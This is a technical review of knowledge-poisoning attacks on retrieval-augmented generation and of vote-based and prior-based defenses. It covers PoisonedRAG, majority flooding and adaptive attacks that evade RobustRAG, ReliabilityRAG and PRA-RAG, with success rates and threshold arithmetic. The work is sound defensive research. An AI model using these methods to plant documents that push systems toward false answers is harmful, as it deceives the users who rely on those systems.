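# Adaptive attacks on retrieval defenses that rely on agreement or on the model's own knowledge

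## How poisoned documents change an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. Without these documents, the model can use only what it learned in training. That knowledge stops at a cutoff date and is thin in specialist fields, and the model sometimes makes things up confidently. Fetching documents reduces all of these problems, and it lets an operator update the system by changing the documents without changing the model. Web search assistants, company help desks and chatbots built on Wikipedia work this way.

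Retrieval also lets anyone who can write to the document collection affect what the model reads, and therefore what it answers, without access to the model itself. A poisoned document is one that an attacker plants in the collection to make the system give an answer of the attacker's choosing. Many of the proposed defenses assume either that most documents on a question are not poisoned or that the model already knows enough to recognize a false claim. An attacker who knows which assumption a system relies on can try to make it fail.

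### From question to answer

A RAG system has a corpus, a retriever and a language model. The corpus is the collection of documents the system searches, such as a company's files, Wikipedia or the web. Operators usually split it into short passages, which researchers also call "documents" or "texts".

The retriever turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts on similar subjects near each other. When a question $q$ arrives, the retriever does the same to the question and scores each passage $d$ by

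$$s(q,d) = \mathrm{sim}\big(f_Q(q),\, f_T(d)\big),$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders for questions and texts (sometimes one and the same) and sim is a dot product or a cosine. The $k$ passages with the highest scores are the top-k; most experiments in this field set $k$ to 5. The system then puts the question and those passages into a prompt, and the model writes its answer from them.

This procedure scores passages by how close they are to the question and never checks whether they are true, so a false passage directly on the topic ranks above a true one that only touches on it. The model receives only the top-k passages, five out of the millions in the corpus.

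### The two conditions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) presented what they describe as the first attack of this kind and derived two conditions that a poisoned document has to meet. The retrieval condition is that the document reaches the top-k for the target question. The generation condition is that the model gives the attacker's answer when it reads that document alone. Reading it alone is a proxy for reading it with other retrieved documents, since a document that works alone is more likely to work among others. The two conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeated the question would rank very high but assert nothing. PoisonedRAG therefore gives each document two parts, one to get it retrieved and one to make the model give the attacker's answer.

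Their comparisons show what happens when an attack meets only one condition. On Natural Questions (NQ), a standard set of factual questions with a corpus of Wikipedia passages, texts that always reached the top five but didn't support any answer produced the attacker's answer on 3% of questions. Strings optimized to steer the model, without regard for the retriever, never reached the top five and produced the attacker's answer on 2%. Fluent false text sometimes meets the retrieval condition without being written for the retriever. On NQ, such text filled about half of the top five, so it produced the attacker's answer on 69% of questions. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one passage, nearly all of it ranked in the top five, and the rate was 100%.

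With both parts in place and five poisoned documents per question, the system gave the attacker's answer on 97% of the target questions from NQ, 99% from HotpotQA and 91% from MS MARCO. The NQ corpus had 2,681,468 clean texts, and the MS MARCO corpus had 8.8 million texts from the web. The model was Google's PaLM 2, and each dataset supplied 100 target questions with short factual answers. Without an attack, the system correctly answered 70% of the questions from NQ, 80% from HotpotQA and 83% from MS MARCO.

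The attack worked because nearly all the passages that reached the model were poisoned. On NQ the share was 96%, even though there were only five poisoned passages in a corpus of 2.7 million.

Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, reran the attack with GPT-4o-mini and measured a 62% success rate on NQ, below the original result. They attributed the gap to the change of model, though they also scored answers differently, which may account for some of it. When they added more passages with the correct answer to the corpus, at two scales, success fell to 11% and then 3%. In the original NQ corpus, the top five results for most questions include only one correct passage, so the planted documents have little competition. This scarcity is partly an artifact of the benchmark, since some real topics have hundreds of good pages,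 though others have none.

A single poisoned document is less effective than several, but it still often changes the answer. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) tested the one-document version of PoisonedRAG against eight models on three datasets and found success rates between 25% and 73%. Newer models were not reliably more resistant. On NQ, the attack succeeded 33% of the time against GPT-4o, 55% against GPT-5.2 and 46% against GPT-5.5.

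Zou and colleagues also tried some general-purpose protections, which mostly failed. Rewording the question before the search cut the attack's success rate on NQ from 97% to 87%. Deleting exact duplicates changed nothing, because no two planted texts were identical. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, could not separate the planted texts from ordinary ones. Fetching 50 passages instead of five left the success rate at 41% on HotpotQA, even though only about one passage in ten was then poisoned. All but the last of these protections use only the wording of questions or documents, whereas later defenses examine what the documents claim.

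### What the percentages count

The percentages above are attack success rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. For $M$ target questions $Q_i$ with attacker's answers $R_i$, a clean corpus $D$ and a set of planted documents $\Gamma$,

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{LLM}(Q_i,\ \text{top-}k \text{ from } D\cup\Gamma) = R_i\big].$$

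In practice, "equals" usually means that the attacker's answer appears somewhere in the response as a string. Zou and colleagues compared string matching with human judgment and found it close enough for their purposes (97% against 98% for PaLM 2, 97% against 92% for GPT-4). String matching can be badly wrong elsewhere, because it also counts responses that mention the false claim in order to reject it. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) reports that one poisoned passage on HotpotQA, with no defense, succeeded 60 times in 100 by string matching, but 35 times when a second model judged whether the answer endorsed the claim.

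ASR and accuracy also need not add up to 100%. In the GPT-4o-mini run on NQ, 62% of answers were the attacker's, 27% were correct, and 11% were neither. Papers calculate ASR over different sets of questions, too. Zhurekbay and colleagues kept only questions that the clean system answers correctly, while the PoisonedRAG set included questions that the system already got wrong, so a gap of ten points between two papers may mean very little.

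### What the attacker can do and know

A threat model states the attacker's powers, and the papers in this field differ on them more than their similar percentages suggest.

These attacks all assume that the attacker can add text to the corpus. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points to sources that any user can edit, such as Wikipedia and Reddit. Insiders can also add text to a company's private files. PoisonedRAG cites an earlier paper's estimate, described there as conservative, that an attacker could tamper with 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

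Studies differ in how many poisoned documents they let the attacker plant. *PoisonedRAG* allows five per question by default. *GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) allows a number that is tiny relative to the corpus and uses five in its main tests. *Practical Poisoning Attacks* and *DenialRAG* allow one, and *DenialRAG* caps it at 100 words. One argument for the stricter limit is that several coordinated documents take more resources and are easier to spot. Another is that Zhang and colleagues found that most of 50 NQ questions had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five, so five planted documents almost automatically outnumber the honest evidence.

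A white-box attacker can read the retriever's parameters, which is realistic when the system uses a public retriever, while a black-box attacker cannot. The distinction hardly mattered for PoisonedRAG, which had a 97% attack success rate on NQ in both settings. No attacker in these papers has access to the language model's parameters. Some papers assume that the attacker knows the correct answer, which is a small assumption because the attacker can ask the system beforehand.

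*DenialRAG* does not assume that the attacker knows which defense is running, if any. Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system's security should not depend on keeping its method secret, supports the opposite assumption. Zou and colleagues invoke it for the retriever, and the same reasoning applies to defenses, many of which have published papers and public code.

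### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed by someone who knows which defense is in use and how it decides. A black-box attacker with one document may be adaptive, while white-box access and a large budget don't make an attacker adaptive without that knowledge. For example, if a system accepts any answer that appears in three of its five passages, an adaptive attacker knows to poison exactly three.

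*Semantic Chameleon (2026)* tested hybrid retrieval, a defense that ranks documents by matching words as well as by embeddings, so that a text tuned only to the embeddings tends to drop out. An adaptive attack that added keywords failed in all 25 configurations, but one that optimized for both rankings at once succeeded 20–44% of the time. If testing had stopped after the keyword attack, hybrid retrieval would have looked secure against an informed attacker. An adaptive test can show that a defense fails, but it can't show that no other attack would succeed.

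### Two families of defense

Jiao and colleagues sort existing defenses into those that aggregate or assess the retrieved evidence, those that use the model's internal knowledge or have the model reflect on its own answers, and those that train a filter. The first two groups roughly match the defenses this report covers.

A consistency-based defense accepts claims that the retrieved documents agree on. RobustRAG, for instance, has the model read passages separately and takes a vote. This requires no outside knowledge of the subject, so it can work on last week's news as well as on geography. But it does require most of the documents that bear on the question to be free of poison. The original PoisonedRAG setup, with 96% of the top five documents poisoned, breaks that assumption even before the attacker adapts to the defense.

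A prior-based defense compares retrieved claims with the model's prior, meaning the answer the model would give from its trained parameters alone and how strongly it favors that answer, and discounts claims that conflict. AstuteRAG, for example, consolidates the passages with the model's own knowledge before answering. Such a defense can in principle work even when every passage in the top-k is poisoned. It relies on the model having a prior on the question, on that prior being right, and on the falsehood differing enough from it to be detected as a conflict. But people use RAG because the model's own knowledge is often missing or out of date. Some systems, such as TrustRAG, combine the families by looking for suspicious clusters of passages and also checking the passages against the model's own knowledge.

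### An illustration in odds

Simple arithmetic shows where each family of defenses can fail. It illustrates how a careful reader should add up evidence and does not describe how language models compute.

Suppose the reader starts with odds of 9 to 1 for the true answer against one particular false answer, and each document that supports the false answer multiplies the odds in its favor by 3. This factor is the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, which is how many times more likely such a document is to appear if its claim is true than if it is false. One document moves the odds to 9 to 3, which leaves the true answer with a probability of 75%. Two documents lower that to 50%, and three lower it to 25%. If the reader starts with even odds, a single document makes the false answer 75% likely.

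The table extends the calculations to five documents. Its last column shows Zou and colleagues' measurements on NQ with PaLM 2 as they varied how many of the five retrieved texts were poisoned.

| Poisoned documents | False answer, prior 9 to 1 | False answer, even prior | Measured ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 75% | 48% |
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 76% |
| 3 | 75% | 96% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 99% | 90% |
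| 5 | 96% | over 99% | 100% |

The columns are not strictly comparable, because the measured one is a share of questions, and each extra poisoned text in that experiment also replaced a clean one among the five. Even so, the results don't fit a model that multiplies the odds by the same factor for each poisoned document. To move a reader from 9 to 1 against the poisoned answer to roughly even odds, as the 48% might suggest, one document would need a factor of about 9. A second document with that factor would then reach 90%, but the experiment found 76%.

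Multiplying is correct only if the documents are independent, meaning each author found out separately. If one person wrote all three, they should count as one document, and the probability of the true answer stays at 75%. If the reader knew that this person would have written them whatever the truth was, they should not count at all. Planting several documents helps the attacker to the extent that a system multiplies when it should not.

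Suppose each honest document multiplies the odds of the truth by 3, as each poisoned one does for the false answer. With an even prior, three poisoned documents and two honest ones give the false answer a probability of 75%, while two poisoned and three honest give the truth 75%. The truth is then favored only if most of the documents are honest, which is the honest-majority assumption. If the reader instead starts with the earlier 9 to 1 prior for the truth, three poisoned documents against two honest ones leave the odds at 81 to 27, so the truth still has a probability of 75%.

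An attacker can add more poisoned documents, which helps as long as the system treats them as independent evidence. They can also target questions where the model's prior belief in the correct answer is weak. The simplest way is to pick questions the model can't reliably answer on its own, so that it initially favors neither the correct answer nor the attacker's. Someone with access to the training data might also weaken the prior belief directly.

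The attacker's remaining choice is how far the false claim lies from the model's prior. The odds of 9 to 1 apply to one false answer, and other false answers start from different odds. If the model believes a treaty was signed in 1848, its odds against 1748 might be a thousand to one, while its odds against 1849 might be only 3 to 1. A single document that shifts the odds threefold would then produce a tie for 1849. The nearer date also conflicts less with the prior, which makes the conflict harder for a check against the prior to detect. However, a claim that close to the prior can't be very wrong, which limits what the attacker can achieve.

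## Taking a vote among separately read documents

When a model reads ten documents in one prompt, a single planted document can change how it interprets the other nine. If the model reads each document separately, the planted one can corrupt only one of the ten answers, and the system can then take a vote. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents a defense that works this way, RobustRAG, and calls the approach isolate-then-aggregate. It also proves that RobustRAG has certified robustness, meaning that no attack within a stated limit, here a number of planted documents, can push the quality of an answer below a stated level. The paper describes RobustRAG as the first defense with such a proof for free-form text.

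### Voting with keywords

With multiple-choice questions the vote is simple, because the most common option wins. Free text is harder, since "1848" and "They signed it in 1848" are the same answer in different words. The first of RobustRAG's two methods therefore counts words instead of whole answers:

1. The model answers the question from each document separately, with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the document has nothing relevant.
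2. The system discards the "I don't know" replies. Call the number of remaining answers $n$.
3. It extracts keywords from each remaining answer (mostly nouns, names, numbers and adjectives, and phrases made of them) and counts how many answers contain each one. A keyword that one answer repeats ten times still counts once.
4. It keeps the keywords whose count is at least $\mu = \min(\alpha n, \beta)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings that the operator chooses.
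5. It sorts the surviving keywords alphabetically, and the model answers the question from that list without seeing the documents again.

The $\alpha n$ term lowers the threshold when few documents answer, since otherwise no keyword might survive, but it also weakens the vote. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 3, and they list $\alpha$ as 0.2 in one place and 0.3 in another. With $\alpha$ at 0.3, if eight of the ten documents give an answer, the threshold is 2.4, so a word has to appear in three answers, and one planted document supplies only one. If only three documents answer, the threshold is 0.9, and a word that appears only in the planted document survives. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, this already happens when five documents answer. The final prompt may then list both the true answer and the false one, and the model has to choose between them.

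### Voting token by token

Keywords lose too much of a long answer, such as a biography, so the second method, decoding aggregation, takes a vote on every token (a word or piece of a word). RobustRAG first drops the documents from which the model is almost certain to answer "I don't know". For each remaining document, the model gives each possible next token a probability based on the question, that document and the answer so far. RobustRAG adds up these probabilities across documents. If the leading token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than $\eta$, RobustRAG writes the leading token. Otherwise it writes the token that the model would choose with no documents.

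Xiang and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0 for short answers, so the fallback matters only in an exact tie, and to 1 or 4 for biographies. Sentence structure determines many of the tokens in a long text, so the model can often predict them without documents, and an attacker who controls only documents cannot influence those predictions.

### Why separate reading is not enough

Suppose a system reads ten documents separately, then pastes the ten answers into a new prompt for the model to reconcile. If one document is planted, its answer could put a long argument or a command into that prompt. Separate reading limits how many answers the attacker controls, but not how much one answer can affect the final step.

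RobustRAG's two methods add that limit. One document can raise any keyword's count by at most 1, and because no probability exceeds 1, it can raise any token's total by at most 1. A planted answer can't exceed these caps by being longer or repeating itself. The caps make it possible to calculate the worst an attacker can do.

### The certificate

The proof allows a strong attacker, who knows the defense, its settings, the model's parameters, the corpus and the question, and who can insert up to $k'$ documents with any content at any rank. RobustRAG has a certified level $\tau$ on a question if

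$$M(r', a) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every answer } r' \text{ the attacker can cause},$$

where $a$ is the correct answer and $M$ scores a response. For factual questions $M$ is 1 or 0, so $\tau = 1$ means that the answer stays correct whatever the attacker writes.

The calculation covers every possible planted text without checking each one, because inserting $k'$ documents pushes the $k'$ lowest-ranked ones out of the top-k and leaves the other $k-k'$ honest documents in place. In multiple choice, the winning option is safe if it leads by more than $k'$ votes among those remaining documents. In the keyword method, the attacker controls only the words that have too few honest votes to pass the threshold but would pass with every planted vote added. The procedure runs the model on every possible combination of those words and records the lowest score. If there are more than about 15 such words,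 there are too many combinations to check, and the question scores zero. The threshold must also be higher than $k'$, because otherwise the planted documents could get a word past it that no honest answer contains.

For the token method, let $A$ and $B$ be the totals of the two leading tokens among the honest documents. The planted documents can shrink the gap by at most $k'$, so the leading token is safe if $A - B > \eta + k'$. With $\eta = 0$, the leading token must pass this test at every step, and one failure leaves the whole question without a guarantee. If $\eta$ is at least $k'$, the attacker can never insert a token of their own, and can at most switch the system between the documents' token and the one the model would write without documents.

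The table shows results for Mistral-7B, a small open model, with ten documents from Google Search, one of them planted. RealtimeQA is a set of questions about current events. The last column gives accuracy when Xiang and colleagues planted false text in the style of PoisonedRAG, repeating it several times within the document.

| Questions | Method | No attack | Certified | Under a poisoning attack |
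| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RealtimeQA | Keywords | 71% | 38% | 72% |
| RealtimeQA | Tokens | 62% | 37% | 56% |
| NQ | Keywords | 61% | 26% | 64% |
| NQ | Tokens | 62% | 29% | 63% |

Without a defense, this attack cut accuracy to 16% on RealtimeQA and 41% on NQ. The certified figures are much lower than the measured ones because every question on which the proof fails counts as zero, including many that no known attack would flip. Accuracy against the best possible attacker lies between the two. Accuracy was much higher on multiple-choice questions, at 71% certified and 81% without an attack. Each figure comes from only 100 questions because certification takes a lot of computation.

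The guarantee also drops, to 28% on RealtimeQA with keywords, if the attacker can edit existing documents as well as add new ones. It shrinks as the number of planted documents grows. Certified accuracy on multiple choice stayed above 50% with three planted documents in ten, but was zero for RobustRAG with five, because clean documents no longer outnumbered the planted ones. Xiang and colleagues focus on cases where fewer than half the documents are corrupted, mostly one in ten. The calculation requires the correct answer, so an operator can use it to rate a defense on a benchmark but not to check whether a particular live answer is safe.

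### Keeping the largest set that doesn't contradict itself

RobustRAG's keyword method did poorly on biographies. In a later test with GPT-4o-mini, it scored 61 out of 100, while a system with no defense scored 81. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025), which shares three authors with RobustRAG, kept the separate reading but replaced the word count with a check for contradictions.

As in RobustRAG, the model answers from each document separately, and the system drops documents that yield "I don't know". A smaller natural language inference (NLI) model, which classifies two statements as contradictory, neutral or one implying the other, then estimates the probability that each pair of answers is contradictory. The system builds a graph with a point for each document and a line between any two whose answers contradict each other. It then finds the largest group of documents with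 no lines between them, called a maximum independent set. Searching every possible group takes milliseconds for up to 20 documents.

If two groups tie for largest, the system prefers the one with the higher-ranked documents. For example, if documents 1, 2 and 3 are compatible, and so are 1, 2 and 5, but no four are, the system keeps 1, 2 and 3. The model then reads those documents together and writes the answer. This preserves detail in long answers, but nothing limits the influence of a planted document that gets into the group. The guarantee therefore covers only which documents the system selects.

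Shen and colleagues prove two versions of this guarantee. In one, if the NLI model never errs and fewer than half the documents are planted, the largest group of mutually compatible documents is exactly the honest ones. The honest documents are all compatible with one another, and any group containing a planted document excludes every honest one, so it is smaller.

The other proof allows errors, but it assumes that at most a fifth of the documents are planted and that the NLI model's errors are independent of one another. The probability that a planted document gets in then falls exponentially as the number of documents grows. For $m$ honest documents, the model must wrongly flag honest pairs as contradictory with a probability below $\mu/m$ and miss real contradictions with a probability below $\frac{(1-\mu)m-1}{(1+\delta)em}$. Here $\mu$ is a constant below one half (not RobustRAG's threshold),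 and $\delta$ is a small positive constant. With eight honest documents, two planted ones and $\mu = 1/4$, the limits are roughly 3% for false alarms and at most 23% for misses. The theorem holds only for a large enough number of documents, so it gives no figure for ten. Shen and colleagues therefore ran simulations in which the NLI model wrongly flagged 5% of honest pairs and missed 20% or 40% of contradictions. Planted documents almost never got in until about three of ten documents, or seven of twenty, were planted.

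The NLI model's errors may not be independent, since a wording that it fails to flag against one honest answer will probably go unflagged against all of them. Shen and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, which steered the model toward an answer naming both the true and the false option, because the NLI model rarely treats such an answer as contradicting the true one. When the planted document ranked first, it entered the final group on 72% of questions, up from 61% for an ordinary attack. But accuracy did not fall (58% against 55%), because the model usually chose the true option when it saw the hedged answer next to plain ones. This is only one adaptive attack on one small model, and Shen and colleagues say that attackers who know the defense better might find others.

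With GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, ReliabilityRAG lost little accuracy, both without an attack and when one planted document contained a prompt injection (a command to the model). Planting a false claim instead produced similar results.

| Task | Defense | No attack | Planted at rank 1 | Planted at rank 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RealtimeQA (accuracy, %) | None | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| | RobustRAG, keywords | 71 | 68 | 70 |
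| | ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |
| Biographies (score out of 100) | None | 81 | 66 | 10 |
| | RobustRAG, keywords | 61 | 60 | 61 |
| | ReliabilityRAG | 80 | 78 | 79 |

Shen and colleagues also built a version for longer lists. It draws 20 random pairs from 50 documents, favoring high ranks, and looks for the largest consistent group among the 20 resulting answers. Its protection depends heavily on the planted document's rank. With Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA, the attack success rate was about 22% when that document ranked first and 1% when it ranked fiftieth. RobustRAG did better at rank one.

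How much using rank helps depends on whether higher-ranked documents are less likely to be malicious. Shen and colleagues argue that this is true of web search, because search engines have spent over two decades fighting manipulation. Xiang and colleagues had declined to use rank because attackers can manipulate it. The experiments don't settle the question, because Shen and colleagues chose the planted document's position themselves and had re-sorted Google's results with a model that scores relevance. In a system that ranks documents by embeddings alone, using rank may even help the attacker, since PoisonedRAG's texts took nearly all of the top five places on NQ.

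### Choosing a central combination

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) takes the majority over combinations of documents, without asking the model for separate answers. By default, the system retrieves eight documents and forms all 56 combinations of three. If a longer list would produce more than 200 combinations, it samples 200 of them. It represents each combination by joining the embeddings of its documents into one vector, then finds the most central combination, the one with the smallest radius that contains more than half of the others. It averages the embeddings of the three documents in that combination, weighted by their similarity to the question, and passes the average to the model as its context.

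The proof needs most combinations to be free of planted documents, which is stricter than needing most documents to be honest. With $K$ documents, $\varepsilon$ of them planted, and combinations of size $n$, the condition is

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{K}{n}.$$

The default setup tolerates one planted document in eight, because 35 of the 56 combinations of three then contain no planted document. With two planted, only 20 combinations are clean, which is less than a majority. Some of the experiments also lack a clean majority. With 20 documents, four of them planted, fewer than half of the combinations of three are clean, but the attack succeeded on at most 2% of questions.

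Even where the condition holds, the certificate only bounds the angle by which planted documents can move the central combination, and doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct. With Mistral-7B, the average bound under attack ranged from 1.21 to 1.55 radians, or about 70 to 90 degrees. Two vectors at 90 degrees have a cosine similarity of zero, so the planted documents could in principle replace the context with something unrelated without violating the bound. To conclude that the system picks a clean combination, Tan and colleagues must also assume that combinations containing a planted document lie measurably farther from the center than most clean ones. They say at one point that they don't assume strict separation, but an appendix calls this condition necessary. An attacker who writes text whose embedding is close to those of honest documents would undermine the assumption. Filters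 that look for clusters of similar passages have the same problem as PRA-RAG.

PRA-RAG performed better in tests than its certificate suggests. With one planted document in eight, it cut the attack success rate on NQ with Mistral-7B from 46% to 1%, while RobustRAG's keyword method cut it to 9%. PRA-RAG's accuracy was slightly lower than RobustRAG's on NQ (62% against 66%) and much lower on HotpotQA (37% against 56%). With Vicuna-7B, another small open model, PRA-RAG did better than RobustRAG on both measures on all three datasets. Tan and colleagues tested four published attacks, none of which targets the way PRA-RAG picks its combination.

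### What the votes depend on

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG need an honest majority among the documents that answer the question, which is often a small group. When Shen and colleagues checked their Google results, the correct answer appeared word for word in only 26% of the documents for RealtimeQA, 31% for NQ and 19% for TriviaQA. With only two or three such documents in ten, three planted ones may be enough to win the vote, and an attacker who can fill the results with agreeing documents defeats it outright. For their tests with several planted documents, Shen and colleagues replaced the irrelevant results with reworded copies of relevant ones. With four of ten documents planted on RealtimeQA, ReliabilityRAG then answered about 52% of questions correctly and RobustRAG about 26%. Both would presumably do worse on the original results, where far fewer honest documents answered the question.

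Voting also requires independent sources, and none of the three designs checks for them. Pages that one person wrote, or that copy the same honest mistake, each get a vote. In Shen and colleagues' test, reworded copies also counted as separate sources, although they added no evidence.

Among these designs, only RobustRAG's token method with $\eta$ above zero falls back on the model's own answer, so its performance depends on what the model already knows. Without documents, Mistral-7B answered 30% of the NQ questions correctly but only 8% of those from RealtimeQA. Raising $\eta$ made RobustRAG more robust to several planted documents in some cases on NQ but not on RealtimeQA, which Xiang and colleagues attribute to this difference in knowledge. When the model cannot answer a question on its own, falling back keeps out the attacker's answer but usually produces another wrong one.

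## Filling the search results with documents that agree

RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG usually outvote one planted document among ten retrieved, so an attacker who knows that a system takes votes can plant more. This attack, called majority flooding, fills the top-k with poisoned documents that support the same false answer. To succeed, these documents must be retrieved and then win the vote among the retrieved documents that answer the question.

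Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2026) distinguish two attack settings in *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention*. In the in-corpus setting, the attacker adds documents to the corpus, and the retriever may or may not pick them. In the in-set setting, the planted documents are already among the retrieved ones. RobustRAG's and ReliabilityRAG's own tests used the in-set setting, so they measure how many planted documents a vote can withstand, but not how hard it is to get that many retrieved.

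### The contest for places

Attackers can easily get their texts retrieved when a system ranks passages by embeddings alone. *PURPOSE* (2026), which presents a newer poisoning attack, found that PoisonedRAG's texts reached the top five on 98% to 100% of questions from NQ, HotpotQA and MS MARCO, with an average rank between 1.0 and 1.2.

A planted document that reaches the top-k adds a vote for the false answer and also pushes out the lowest-ranked honest document. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures these effects separately by sorting attacked questions into four groups, according to whether the top ten contains honest evidence and whether it contains poison. A better way of combining the documents might still find the true answer when both are present, but voting can't recover it when only poison is. The attack success rate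 doesn't distinguish these two cases.

Legitimate documents compete with planted ones for places in the search results, so a larger corpus should make flooding harder. *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026) tested this with an attack that plants one fluent document per question. When the corpus grew from 100,000 to 21 million passages, the planted document reached the top ten on 74% of questions, down from 86%, and the attack's success rate fell from 60% to 42%. These drops are modest for a corpus 210 times as large, probably because most of the added passages were general Wikipedia text that didn't answer the target questions. Zhang and colleagues saw a much larger drop when they added passages with the correct answers.

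### The contest for votes

An attacker can win a vote with fewer than half of the search results, because documents that lead the model to reply "I don't know" aren't counted. Xiang and colleagues therefore divide honest documents into useful and noisy ones, and hold that a robust answer is possible only when the useful ones outnumber the planted ones. Otherwise, they argue, even a person relying only on those documents couldn't work out the right answer. RobustRAG doesn't try to protect questions in these cases.

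How often the condition holds depends on how many of the retrieved documents are useful. Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) say in *TrustRAG* that in many scenarios roughly 70% of retrieved documents don't directly contain the true answer, citing Wang and colleagues' 2024 paper on AstuteRAG. Shen and colleagues found similar shares in Google results, where between 69% and 81% of their documents lacked the answer.

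Suppose that a share $u$ of the honest documents answer the question correctly, and that $m$ of the $k$ retrieved documents are planted. The attacker then has $m$ votes against $u(k-m)$, and leads when

$$\frac{m}{k} > \frac{u}{1+u}.$$

If every honest document yields an answer, the attacker needs more than half the places in the search results to win the vote. If only 30% of the honest documents do, about 23% of the places are enough. For example, three planted documents in ten supply three votes, while the seven honest ones supply about two. In Shen and colleagues' results for TriviaQA, only 19% of honest documents yield an answer, so two planted documents in ten are enough.

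These are averages, so one question may have ten useful documents while another has none. A benign document without the answer may also lead the model to guess instead of abstaining. These guesses will often differ, so they seldom give any one competing answer much support.

### Two examples with RobustRAG's threshold

RobustRAG's keyword method keeps every keyword that appears in at least $\min(\alpha n, \beta)$ of the $n$ answers, so it can keep both a true answer and a false one. Both examples here use $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 3$, and their outcomes are the same with $\alpha = 0.2$.

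In the first example, four planted documents and two honest ones yield answers, and the other four of the ten yield none. With six answers, the threshold is 1.8. The false answer has four votes and the true one has two, so both are kept. The model then chooses between them from an alphabetical list, whose order doesn't show that the false answer had twice as many votes. If the model knows something about the subject, it may still pick the true answer despite its having fewer votes.

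In the second example, seven planted documents and one honest document each give an answer. The threshold is now 2.4, so the true answer, with one vote, falls below it and the model receives only the false answer.

The table gives the number of planted documents needed for other splits, assuming the system retrieves ten documents, all the planted documents agree, and all the honest answers agree.

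| Honest documents that answer | Planted, for the false answer to survive | Planted, for the true answer to disappear |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | impossible |
| 5 | 3 | impossible |

The threshold never rises above $\beta$, so three matching answers always survive, whether honest or planted, no matter how many honest documents give a different answer.

### Measured results by number of planted documents

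Zhou and colleagues tested the keyword method on systems that retrieve five documents. In their main table, for HotpotQA with the open model Llama-3.1-8B, a prompt-injection attack succeeded against RobustRAG 4% of the time, while PoisonedRAG succeeded 93% of the time. They treat the prompt injection as equivalent to one planted document. The PoisonedRAG figure apparently comes from the test with five planted documents, since the other defenses' results in that column match the appendix figures for a poisoning rate of 100%.

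The two figures come from different attacks, so comparing them exaggerates the effect of planting more documents. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, PoisonedRAG already had a 50% success rate against RobustRAG with one planted document. The fairer comparison is between 50% with one document and about 90% with five.

The next table gives the attack success rates reported in *TrustRAG* at each poisoning rate. A later version of the paper defines this rate as the number of poisoned texts added to the corpus divided by the number of clean documents the retriever should return. With five clean documents, a rate of 20% means one planted text, although the poisoned share of the documents actually retrieved may differ.

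| Planted documents | HotpotQA, Llama, no defense | HotpotQA, Llama, RobustRAG | NQ, Llama, RobustRAG | NQ, Mistral-Nemo, RobustRAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 81% | 50% | 27% | 9% |
| 2 | 94% | 57% | 46% | 45% |
| 3 | 94% | 76% | 63% | 54% |
| 4 | 97% | 87% | 75% | 59% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 83% | 60% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that RobustRAG fails once planted documents outnumber clean ones, but their results show problems earlier. With Mistral-Nemo on NQ, the biggest jump came between one planted document and two, when three of the five documents could still be honest. Abstention is a likely reason. With five documents and $\alpha$ at 0.3, the threshold can't exceed 1.5, so two matching planted answers always pass, while an honest answer given by only one document is filtered out once at least four documents answer.

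The exact numbers may be unreliable, because the main table and the appendix give different results for RobustRAG with Llama-3.1-8B at full poisoning. The main table reports 93% on HotpotQA, 68% on NQ and 95% on MS MARCO, while the appendix reports 89%, 83% and 68%. The upward trend is more reliable, since it appears with all three models that Zhou and colleagues tested.

With GPT-4o on NQ, RobustRAG's voting lowered the attack success rate, but the system gave fewer correct answers than an undefended one at every poisoning rate. With three planted documents, it answered 20% of questions correctly, compared with 37% without a defense. With five, it answered 1% correctly, compared with 20%. By contrast, with Llama-3.1-8B and three planted documents, RobustRAG raised accuracy from 3% to 23%. GPT-4o answered 76% of these questions correctly without any documents, so basing the final answer on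 a short list of keywords may have hurt it more than Llama. In the HotpotQA test, PoisonedRAG's attack success rate was 93% against RobustRAG but 41% against AstuteRAG, which also consults the model's own knowledge.

### When one document wins the vote

A vote should defeat a single planted document whenever two honest documents agree. Qian tested a defense modeled on RobustRAG, in which Llama-2-7B-Chat answers from each passage separately and the most common answer wins. Two answers count as the same if their embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.85. A second model judged whether each response endorsed the false answer. On NQ, the defense cut the attack success rate from 57.5% to 38.2% with five retrieved passages and to 31.4% with ten.

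The planted document reached the top five on 77% of questions. Given the attack's 38.2% success rate, this suggests that the document won the vote about half the time when it was retrieved. It had only one of a possible five votes, so it could win only if no two other passages gave matching answers, or if the similarity test grouped a true answer with a false one. The first seems common in this corpus, which includes many "hard negatives", passages that resemble an answer to the question but don't contain one. The second might happen when short answers differ only by a digit or a name, since the test is based on embeddings.

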